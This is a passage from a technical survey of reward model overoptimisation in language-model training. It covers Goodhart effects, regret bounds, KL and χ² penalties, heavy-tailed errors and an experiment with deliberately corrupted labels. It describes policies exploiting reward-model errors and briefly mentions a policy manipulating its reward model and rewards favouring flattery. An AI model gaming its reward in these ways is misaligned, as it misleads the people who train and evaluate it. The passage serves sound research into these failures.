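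These returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimise, should grow with log M, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, but did not train policies. They also used the oracle's scores to locate each peak, which a developer without an oracle could not do.

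*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the oracle. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit the data with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data support the general shape more than the exact formula.

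The newest extension, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), covers generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. Larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher oracle ratings. The paper fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations, with no repeated runs, and does not present the fit as a universal law.

### Why the oracle's score falls

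Random noise in the reward model would slow progress but would not reverse it. Suppose the reward r equals the oracle's score g plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that outputs with reward r then have an average oracle score of

E[g] + (r − E[r]) · Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of g, each extra point of reward brings 0.8 points of oracle score, however far the optimisation goes. The reward model's correlation with the oracle is √0.8. For normal variables, that gives a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(√0.8)/π, or about 85%, which isn't especially high.

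Since their oracle scores did fall, Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike the training outputs. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

Best-of-n sampling can often return bad outputs even when the reward model's pairwise accuracy is nearly perfect. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a policy's outputs is bad but gets the top reward, and that the reward model ranks all the others correctly. Two random outputs include a bad one with probability 1 − 0.999², or 0.2%, so pairwise accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for n = 1,000.

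To turn this into a curve, let the good outputs' oracle scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give the bad ones 0. The best of n good outputs then scores n/(n + 1) on average:

| n | KL by the usual formula (nats) | Chance of a bad output | Average oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |
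| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The oracle's score rises until about n = 32 and then collapses, while the reward rises at every step. The reward model with 85% accuracy would have kept improving the outputs throughout. The outcome depends on where a reward model's errors are, which a count of errors on random pairs does not show.

An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. A test set of 500 random pairs contains 1,000 outputs, so it has a 37% chance of including no bad output, in which case the reward model scores 100%. A larger test set would contain some, but the reward model would still score about 99.8%, which few developers would see as a warning.

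### When low error guarantees low regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that optimising a learned reward changes the distribution of outputs, so its accuracy on a test set may not last. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much can go wrong for a language model and a single prompt. They define three quantities:

- The error ε² is the average of (r(x, y) − g(x, y))² over outputs y from the starting policy π₀.
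- The regret of a policy π is J(π\*) − J(π), where J is a policy's average oracle score and π\* is some better policy that one would like to match.
- The coverage coefficient C is the average of π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over outputs from π\*. If π\* draws only from the best 1% of the starting policy's outputs, in the same proportions as π₀, then C is 100.

Good coverage therefore means a low C: the starting policy already produces the desirable outputs fairly often.

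Their negative result holds for any algorithm that has access to the reward model but not the oracle. For any C of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, some oracle and some reward model with average squared error ε² leave the algorithm with a regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²). If ε² is 0.001 and C is 1,000, the regret can be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A simplified proof uses the same arithmetic as the rare-error example. Take a group of outputs that the starting policy produces with probability 1/C, and a reward model that scores every output 0.5. Suppose the oracle scores the rare group either 0.5 + Δ or 0.5 − Δ, and everything else 0.5. The reward model's error is Δ²/C in either case, so an error of ε² allows Δ = √(C·ε²). An algorithm that gives the rare group a probability of w loses (1 − w)Δ in the first case and wΔ in the second. The algorithm receives the same rewards in both cases,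 so w is the same in both, and in one of them the loss is at least Δ/2.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret. If every possible output has a probability of at least p under π₀, a reward model with a mean squared error of ε² is off by at most ε/√p on any single output. Choosing the output with the highest modelled reward then gives a regret of at most 2ε/√p. This guarantee has no practical value for language models. A 100-token output whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so ε would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, and many outputs are much rarer.

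Coverage gives a more useful condition. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a reward model's average absolute error on the outputs of any policy π is at most √(C(π)·ε²), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient with π in the place of π\*. If π has at least as high an average reward as π\*, its regret is therefore at most

√(C(π\*)·ε²) + √(C(π)·ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the reward model undervalues the good policy, and the second the risk that it overvalues the chosen policy. A developer can hope that the first is small, since good outputs may well be common. The second is more dangerous, because an optimiser searches for high rewards and may find them in outputs that π₀ almost never produces. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same distinction for learning from a fixed dataset. Maximising the learned reward needs data that cover every policy the optimiser might end up with,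 whereas a pessimistic method, which discounts rewards supported by little evidence, needs only data that cover the optimal policy.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret which, apart from constants and logarithms, is

C/n + √(n·ε²)

With more draws, the first term shrinks because a good output becomes more likely, and the second grows because more of the reward model's mistakes turn up. They construct cases where regret grows like √(n·ε²), so the rise doesn't come only from a weakness in the proof. With the best n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so reducing ε a thousandfold lowers the bound only a hundredfold.

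These lower bounds describe worst cases, in which the oracle is chosen after seeing the reward model so that the reward model's errors do the most damage. Real reward models may score many strange outputs too low, which makes the optimiser miss good outputs but doesn't steer it towards bad ones. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, so the bounds may be too pessimistic.

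Their experiments support that caution, since even very heavy selection was clearly harmful with only one of the four reward models tested. They ran best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, using the correct answer as the oracle. Accuracy ended up 5.6% below the starting policy's with the weakest reward model, and rose by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with the other three.

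### What a KL penalty can repair

In the rare-error example, the effect of a KL penalty depends on how far the bad outputs' reward lies above the rest. Let the good outputs' rewards equal their oracle scores, between 0 and 1, and apply the formula for the optimal policy, π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β):

| Reward of bad outputs | β | Share of bad outputs | Average oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.89 |
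| 2 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.58 |

All three rows have the same ranking and therefore the same pairwise accuracy. If the reward model overrates the bad outputs only slightly, a modest penalty is enough. If it overrates them a lot, a much stronger penalty stops the policy from producing them but also gives up most of the possible improvement, since the starting policy already averages 0.5. Clipping the rewards at a maximum would make the second case more like the first. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a performance guarantee for KL-penalised training under partial coverage, provided the learned reward is bounded, and notes that developers commonly clip or normalise rewards anyway.

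The regret bound helps explain why KL is an imperfect safeguard. The coverage coefficient is the average of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), while KL is the average of its logarithm, so a small chance of an output that is extremely rare under π₀ adds little to KL. Suppose a policy behaves like π₀ 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time writes an output that π₀ would write once in a million. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but its coverage coefficient is 101, so the bound on its average error is about ten times as large as for π₀.

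*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed here means that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

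The construction gives outputs with rewards above t a total probability of c/t, which adds about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly (c/t)·log((c/t)/P(r > t)), which approaches zero as t grows. For example, if P(r > t) = 1/t², c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by about ten points with a KL divergence under 0.0002 nats. If the oracle's scores are light-tailed, so that only the reward model's errors reach such extremes, the new policy is no better than the starting one.

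Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the oracle's score, and that score has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average oracle score without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. For example, errors that depend on the output's length or style would violate it.

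They also looked at the tails of two real reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. An automated search for high-reward token sequences also found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This makes the catastrophic case unlikely for that reward model, though light tails do not rule out ordinary overoptimisation.

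Gao and colleagues found that the oracle's score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well as the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. This divergence equals ½(C(π) − 1), so the new penalty acts directly on the quantity in the regret bound. Their algorithm accepts or rejects sampled outputs to approximate the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty. With a well-chosen penalty, its regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound, and drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee. In the mathematics experiment, it turned a 5.6% loss with the weakest reward model into a 0.9% gain, but it did no better than best-of-n with the two strongest.

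### What fresh labels can repair

The other remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs, where errors that were rare before optimisation can be common. In the rare-error example, one in 1,000 random outputs is bad, but 63% of the outputs chosen by best-of-1,000 are bad. Excluding pairs in which both outputs are bad, the reward model's pairwise accuracy drops from 99.8% on the original outputs to about 23% on the new ones.

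Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The final oracle score is then

G(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the gain from fresh labels is b·d·log k. A second round adds 0.69·b·d, a third 0.41·b·d and a fourth 0.29·b·d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds with a large reward model as the oracle. Overoptimisation lessened from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

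Fresh labels can correct only errors that the policy has already exposed, and only where the reward model disagrees with the oracle. If the oracle is wrong about what people want, a reward model trained on more of its labels learns the same mistake. Gao and colleagues name this second source of overoptimisation as the main limitation of their work, because an experiment that treats a reward model as the ground truth cannot detect it.

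### Distances that bound regret

A different approach is to replace accuracy with a measure of agreement that does limit regret. The best-known proposals come from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where an agent takes many steps and the reward depends on the state s, the action and the next state s′. Two such rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. This does not change which policy is best, because the amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted, after discounting, when it leaves.

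Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential shaping from both rewards, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If an agent optimises the second reward perfectly, its regret under the first, R, is at most

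16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of R. K is again a matter of coverage: no step may be more than K times as common under either reward's optimal policy as in the chosen distribution.

A reward called "Mirage" was built to show what happens when coverage fails. An agent had to get round a wall to a goal, and Mirage was correct everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. Measured on the steps of a randomly moving agent, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward learned by regression, at 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage ended with a true return of −30.4, against −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward. Measured on an expert's steps, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.00005. The distance rose to 0.397 only when it was measured on a mixture of random and expert movement,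 which visited the spot often enough. This is the same rare-error problem as before, and a better formula for the distance does not remove it.

Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC on other grounds. ‖R‖₂ can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward, and the bound then gives no useful limit on the share of attainable reward at risk. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Moving reward between the possible results of an action, while keeping the action's expected reward the same, doesn't change any policy's value, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that such changes alone can bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

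Their alternative is STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), the distance that Patel and colleagues applied to toxicity rewards. In its general form it removes both kinds of irrelevant difference before rescaling and comparing the rewards. Suppose an agent moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Its loss under the true reward is then at most

U · (best policy's true return − worst policy's true return) · d

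where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment. There is a matching lower bound: some such move always loses at least a fixed share of the same quantity. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and up to 0.873 for the STARC versions that Skalse and colleagues highlight.

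Those environments had 32 states and four actions, small enough to calculate the distance exactly. In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and noise inflates the estimate. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and a distance of 1.7 between a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but a guarantee based on the size of the distance would no longer hold.

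For a language model, removing the irrelevant differences is easy. If the whole output counts as one action, potential shaping can only add a constant to all rewards for the same prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average reward removes it. Choosing which outputs to compare the rewards on is harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ outputs of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. A uniform sample would therefore measure agreement on text unlike anything the learned reward was trained on. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a similar objection to EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Sampling from the policy avoids the gibberish but makes K enormous for any output that the policy rarely writes and an optimiser might find.

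The normalisation in STARC's bound is no easier to compute, because it requires the oracle's scores for the best and worst policies, and finding the best policy is the problem the reward model was supposed to solve. Patel and colleagues' STARC distances for recovered toxicity rewards describe how closely the scores matched on the sampled texts, but they do not bound how much a policy could lose by moving away from those texts.

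## Ten reward models with deliberately corrupted labels

A developer choosing between reward models cannot compute a regret bound and usually has only their pairwise accuracies on some test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well such accuracies predict the result of optimising each reward. To get many reward models with known oracles, they corrupted training labels.

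### Ninety pairs from ten models

Wen and colleagues pooled eight public sets of comparisons into 112,400 pairs and held back 7,052 for validation. They made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of randomly flipped labels, so that the rejected output counted as the preferred one. Labels flipped in one version were also flipped in every version with a larger share, so a version with 10% flipped and one with 25% flipped disagree on 15% of the labels. They trained one reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

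Each of the ten reward models served as the oracle for the other nine, giving 90 ordered pairs. The oracle therefore usually had corrupted labels too. This is not a problem, because the experiment only measures how agreement between two rewards relates to the loss from optimising one in place of the other.

The policy also started as Llama-3-Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimised it with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. They measured the outcome by

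normalised drop ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

where J is again a policy's average oracle score, π₀ the starting policy and π the policy optimised against the learned reward, while π\* now stands for the policy optimised against the oracle with the same settings. Suppose the average oracle score starts at 0.2, reaches 0.8 with the learned reward and would have reached 1.0 with the oracle. The ratio is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that using the learned reward cost nothing, 0 means no improvement over the starting policy, and a negative ratio means harm.

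A higher ratio is therefore better, although its name suggests a loss and Wen and colleagues use it to measure regret. When they write that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", they mean that more accurate reward models gave better policies. Regret in the ordinary sense would be 1 minus the ratio.

With best-of-n, the ratio cannot exceed 1 on a given set of draws, because no choice from those draws can score higher than the oracle's choice. The ratio can exceed 1 with PPO if training against the oracle happens to go badly, and it becomes unstable if that training produces little gain.

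### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

Spearman's correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.656 for best-of-n and 0.465 for PPO. This means the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO.

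A developer who will use only one reward model cares most about the top of the ranking. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate reward model for each oracle and gave it a score of 1 if its policy was the best of the nine, 1/2 if its policy was second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO. Picking a reward model at random would give an average of 0.31.

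The PPO correlation is not reliable to three decimal places. Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty using the same ten reward models. The setting without a penalty should have reproduced the main experiment, but its Spearman correlation was 0.484 instead of 0.610. That difference is almost as large as the gap between best-of-n and PPO. Penalties of 0.05 and 0.10 gave 0.669 and 0.627, which might be a real improvement or the same variation.

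Accuracy is also limited as a predictor because it is symmetric. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, B agrees with A on 80% too, so the 90 ordered pairs of models have only 45 different accuracies. But the loss from optimising A when B is the oracle can differ from the loss in the reverse case, and the measured drop ratios showed no obvious symmetry. For example, when the model with clean labels was the oracle, its score hardly fell as best-of-n selected more heavily, but when the model with 15% of labels flipped was the oracle, its score fell noticeably with nearly all the other reward models, even at similar accuracies.

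### Choosing test outputs and prompts

One might expect accuracy to predict better when the test outputs come from the model that will be optimised. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome for each source of test outputs:

| Source of test outputs | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own, from various models | 0.753 | 0.610 |
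| Llama-3-8B, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Outputs from the starting policy gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. Results for the four single models have uncertainties of about 0.03 to 0.05, and many of the differences are small by comparison. Razin and colleagues' case for on-policy accuracy concerns outputs from the current policy, not the policy before training, so this result does not contradict it.

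The quality of the test outputs mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked the outputs for each prompt by oracle score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better output came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the better output ranked high and the worse one came from the middle. They suggest that PPO optimises harder and so depends more on the order among good outputs. This is plausible, though best-of-1,280 also selects severely.

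The match between test prompts and training prompts had a clearer effect with best-of-n than with PPO. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.610 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, mathematics accuracy was the worst predictor of the mathematics outcome, at 0.145, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best, at 0.313. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, which trains one policy on all of them, whereas best-of-n handles each prompt separately.

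GPT-4o also rewrote a growing share of the test prompts. As that share grew, the correlation changed little for best-of-n but weakened steadily for PPO.

Collecting more outputs per prompt raised the correlation slightly. Five outputs form ten pairs, and measuring accuracy on all ten instead of a single pair raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Of the other measures tried on five outputs, a recent rank correlation called ξ did best, at 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO.

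ξ's lead over accuracy is only 0.021 and 0.017, which may be noise. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two must rank reward models identically, yet their reported correlations with the outcome differ by 0.009 and 0.015.

Wen and colleagues found that more outputs per prompt were generally better than more prompts when the total number of outputs was fixed. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons was fixed instead, more outputs per prompt still helped best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave PPO no significant advantage.

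Expected calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063. It groups pairs by the size of the reward gap and compares each group's accuracy with the accuracy implied by the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that gives every output nearly the same score, in random order, is well calibrated but useless, because its actual and implied accuracy are both about 50%. Doubling all the rewards of a good model would worsen its calibration without changing any best-of-n choice.

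### What accuracy implies under normal noise

Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy should relate to the result of optimisation using Gao and colleagues' model, in which the reward equals the oracle's score plus independent normal noise. The loss from selecting partly for lucky noise is called regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the effects grouped under Goodhart's law. Wen and colleagues wrote the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but the arcsine formula that turned a correlation of √0.8 into an accuracy of 85% gives it exactly.

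Draw two outputs for the same prompt. Let u be the difference between their oracle scores, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their rewards, rescaled in the same way, can be written as

ρu + √(1 − ρ²) · v

where ρ is the correlation between r and g, and v is another standard normal variable, independent of u. Seen as a point in the plane, (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The oracle prefers the first output on one side of the line u = 0. The reward model prefers it on one side of a second line, which crosses the first at an angle of arccos ρ. The two disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which together cover 2 · arccos ρ of the full 2π. Therefore

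accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Statisticians usually write this in terms of Kendall's τ, as τ = (2/π) · arcsin ρ, the form in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) calls it Greiner's relation, after a work of 1909. Solving for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π · (accuracy − 1/2)):

| Accuracy | ρ | ρ² | Noise variance ÷ oracle variance |
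|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

At 75% accuracy, half of the variance in the reward is noise. The value of ρ² is also the oracle score gained per extra point of reward. Wen and colleagues call this the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher value is better here too.

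The normalised drop ratio for best-of-n is ρ. Let mₙ be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Selecting by the oracle raises the expected oracle score by mₙ standard deviations. Selecting by the reward gives an output whose expected reward is mₙ standard deviations above average, and for normal variables its expected oracle score is ρ · mₙ above average, in the same units. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits the general result, which covers an output of any rank, to David and Galambos. Since mₙ cancels, best-of-n keeps a fraction ρ of the oracle's gain at every n.

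A reward model with 75% accuracy would therefore gain 1.25 standard deviations at n = 16 and 2.29 at n = 1,000, in both cases 71% of what the oracle would gain. The oracle would need only about 56 draws to gain the 2.29 standard deviations that the reward model gains with 1,000. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds less than 4%.

### Why real pairs leave the curve

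If the normal model held, accuracy would determine the drop ratio for best-of-n, and the Spearman correlation would be close to 1. Wen and colleagues instead found reward models far from the predicted curve.

Part of the scatter can come from averaging over prompts. Suppose two reward models both have 75% accuracy, but one orders 75% of pairs correctly on every prompt, while the other orders all pairs correctly on half the prompts and guesses on the rest. If the oracle's scores are equally spread out on all prompts, the first model has a drop ratio of 0.71 and the second only 0.50. The second model's ratio rises to 0.75 if the scores are three times as spread out on the prompts it gets right, and falls to 0.25 if they are three times as spread out on the others. This is because the drop ratio gives more weight to prompts where the choice of output makes a bigger difference, while accuracy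 counts all prompts equally.

The errors may also depend on the quality of the output. The formula can still hold in that case, because its derivation needs only that r and g are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classes jointly normal errors as benign even when they are correlated with the goal. The formula can fail when errors are larger for some outputs than for others.

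*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers, where the rewards within each group follow a normal distribution. Right answers have a mean reward of μ₁ and a standard deviation of σ₁, and wrong answers have μ₀ and σ₀. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

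n = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²))

Let the means differ by 1 and let σ₁ be 1. If σ₀ is 1.3, pairwise accuracy is 73% and the crossover comes at about n = 260. Raising σ₀ to 1.5 lowers accuracy only to 71% but moves the crossover to about n = 7. A two-point drop in accuracy would hardly worry a developer, but here it accompanies a reduction in the useful number of draws by a factor of about 35.

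Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which the reward equals the oracle's score on average at every level of quality. The oracle's scores follow a standard normal distribution. The reward adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to scores between −1 and 1, and matches the oracle exactly for all other outputs. Outputs with a reward of 2 then have an average oracle score of 0.87, but those with a reward of 4 average only 0.29, because nearly all of them are outputs scoring between −1 and 1 that received large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the reward grows. By direct calculation it rises back towards 1, which is still low given that the reward grows without limit.

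Gao and colleagues also discuss failures that involve more than noise. In the causal kind, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, if answers are longer only because they are more informative, selecting for length adds words without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so it would not explain a falling oracle score. They thought the models they tested were not capable of the adversarial kind, in which the policy manipulates the reward model.

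### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of the error distribution matters even when errors are independent of quality. An output can earn a very high reward by being very good, by having a very large error, or by some of both. With normal distributions, some of both is most likely, so outputs with higher rewards are also better. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high reward most likely comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about quality.

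Kwa and colleagues formalise this in two theorems about outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t. Both assume that the errors are independent of the oracle's score. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail and the oracle's scores have a much lighter one, the average oracle score of these outputs returns to the starting policy's average as t grows. If the errors' tail is lighter than any exponential, the average can grow without limit, as in their result for KL-penalised training.

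*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that an overall correlation gives little information about this. In one example, the true goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are tiny but follow a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−3.5). Pairwise accuracy is more than 98%. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the average goal rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. Past a certain point, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. This happens because an output with a low true score needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and very large power-law errors tend to overshoot by more.

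From this they derive a rough rule that, when errors follow a power law, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation ρ of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or roughly best-of-7. If the errors are normally distributed, the same correlation corresponds to an accuracy of 95.5%, and best-of-n would keep 99% of the oracle's gain at any n.

Best-of-n does at least limit how fast the reward itself can grow. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit, since Kwa and colleagues showed that policies can get huge rewards with almost no KL divergence.

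Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of open reward models, which looked light. They therefore think the falling oracle scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

For developers with labelled outputs, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring the true quality of the highest-reward outputs, alongside ordinary ranking accuracy, and using the result to cap n. On PPE, a public benchmark, the worst shortfalls among top-scoring outputs were concentrated in code generation. Caps chosen on one part of the data improved results on the rest by about as much as a competing method that softens the selection.

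### How far random flips resemble real errors

Random flips are among the least harmful errors a training set can contain. If people prefer one output with probability P and a share α of the labels is flipped, the observed probability is

α + (1 − 2α) · P

As long as α is below one half, this stays on the same side of 50% as P. With 30% of labels flipped, a preference of 90% becomes 66%. The reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, but the order is unchanged. A reward model with enough data would still learn the right ranking, so flips do harm mainly by making limited data less informative. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models were fairly robust to flipped labels on every dataset it tested.

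A reward that ranks every output in the oracle's order would also be enough to guarantee some improvement. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the best policy under KL-penalised training with such a reward scores higher with the oracle than the starting policy does.

Human labellers are more likely to confuse two outputs of similar quality than to prefer a terrible answer to an excellent one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by making the chance of a correct label σ(β · gap), where gap is the difference between the oracle's scores for the two outputs and β sets the labeller's reliability. With β = 1, a labeller gets a pair with a gap of 0.1 right 52% of the time and a pair with a gap of 3 right 95% of the time, whereas random flips corrupt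 both pairs equally often.

Systematic errors are a bigger omission. Nishimori and colleagues mention a labeller who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, regardless of quality. More labels from that person would only strengthen the reward model's preference for GPT-4's style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many such biases found in reward models, including preferences for length, agreement with the user, expressed confidence and redundant whitespace. These features are correlated, and the paper argues that correcting for length alone can push the policy towards flattery or overconfidence instead.

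Individual biases can look minor on a test set. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how strongly rewards depend on whether a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. This dependence accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. In the normal model, noise of that size would do little harm. But a policy can learn to produce a favoured style in every output, while it cannot learn to exploit random noise, so these percentages, measured on ordinary outputs, may understate the damage after training.

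The design of the flipping experiment probably favours accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models share an architecture, base model and set of prompts, and differ mainly in how much noise their labels contain. Accuracy is well suited to detecting that difference. Two reward models from different developers might have equal accuracy but quite different biases.

Wen and colleagues also tried two other sources of disagreement, using best-of-n. They trained one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all on the same data, and another set on growing portions of the dataset, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for the reward models trained on different amounts of data. Wen and colleagues suggest that these models agreed too closely for accuracy to distinguish them, and a developer comparing several strong candidates would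 face the same difficulty.

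## A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

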